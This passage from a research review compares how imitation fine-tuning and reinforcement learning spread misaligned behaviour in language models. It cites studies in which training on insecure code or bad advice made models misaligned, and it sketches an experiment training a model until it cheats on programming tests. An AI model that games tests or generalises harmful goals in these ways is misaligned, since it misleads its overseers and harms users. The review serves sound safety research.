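*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping training early removed it and kept an average of 93% of the task performance.

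Some of the measured rates may also overstate the problem. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and fine-tuning on scatological preferences led to them 4.5% of the time. Other researchers have sometimes got similar rates from malicious data, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious.

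Training on good behaviour can also generalise widely. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) added a small amount of training on beneficial traits to an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples could undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Both imitation and reinforcement can spread good or bad behaviour far beyond the original subject of the training, whether or not the developers intended it.

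### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To find out which method fails worse, researchers would have to start both learners from the same model, teach them the same lesson with the same tasks and amount of training, and test them equally far from what they had practised. Existing studies meet only some of these conditions.

Wang and colleagues used both methods to train models to give bad advice, but used different models for each method. Yudelson and Ivanov used the same two models for both methods, and fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned both models while reinforcement learning didn't. This difference could come from what the models were taught rather than the method, because the fine-tuning examples showed an author harming an unsuspecting user, while the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded cheating on a test.

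Other studies matched the training more closely but measured something else. Hou et al. and Ren et al. compared test scores. Pari et al. came closer to comparing failures. They measured how much models had forgotten when both methods had reached the same accuracy on the new task, but this doesn't show whether the models had acquired a bad goal.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) isolated one difference between imitation and reinforcement learning, which is whose answers the learner trains on. A misaligned teacher taught copies of the same model using harmless prompts. Some copies imitated the teacher's answers, while others wrote their own and the teacher scored each word. The copies that wrote their own answers became more misaligned, so learning from its own attempts doesn't protect a model from a bad teacher. However, all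 the copies learned from a teacher's judgements, and none from a reward for results.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that training a model on its own responses gave some protection in a different set-up, where GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned with an inoculation prompt and then tested with the same prompt, word for word. The model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, and 22% if it had trained on another model's. Training on their own responses helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

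A fair comparison also has to test both learners on the same kind of change from training. Askin and colleagues trained models to misbehave at one kind of task, such as giving advice, on one subject, such as medicine. The misbehaviour carried over more strongly to advice about finance than to summaries of medical texts. A study that tested one learner on a new subject and the other on a new kind of task would therefore make the second look better behaved, whatever the training method.

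Hou and colleagues' method for comparing successes would also work for comparing failures. Researchers could train one copy of a model by reinforcement until it cheats on programming tests, and record its attempts. They would train a second copy to imitate a matched number of those attempts until it cheats equally often. A third and fourth copy would get the same two kinds of training with the cheats disabled. All four would answer the same unrelated questions. No study published by December 2026 appears to have done this.

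The grading would have to be the same for every copy, and the results shouldn't depend on one choice of threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recalculates its rates under 15 combinations of thresholds for this reason. It also adjusts for how often the original model $M$ already misbehaved. If $r$ is the rate of misalignment and $M'$ is the model after fine-tuning, the adjusted change is

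$$\frac{r(M')-r(M)}{1-r(M)}$$

A rise from 5% to 24% and a rise from 50% to 60% both give 0.2, because each is a fifth of the largest rise possible. This matters if researchers repeat the experiment on several models with different starting rates. They would also need many runs of each method, since a difference of 26 percentage points between methods would mean little if two runs of the same method can differ by that much.
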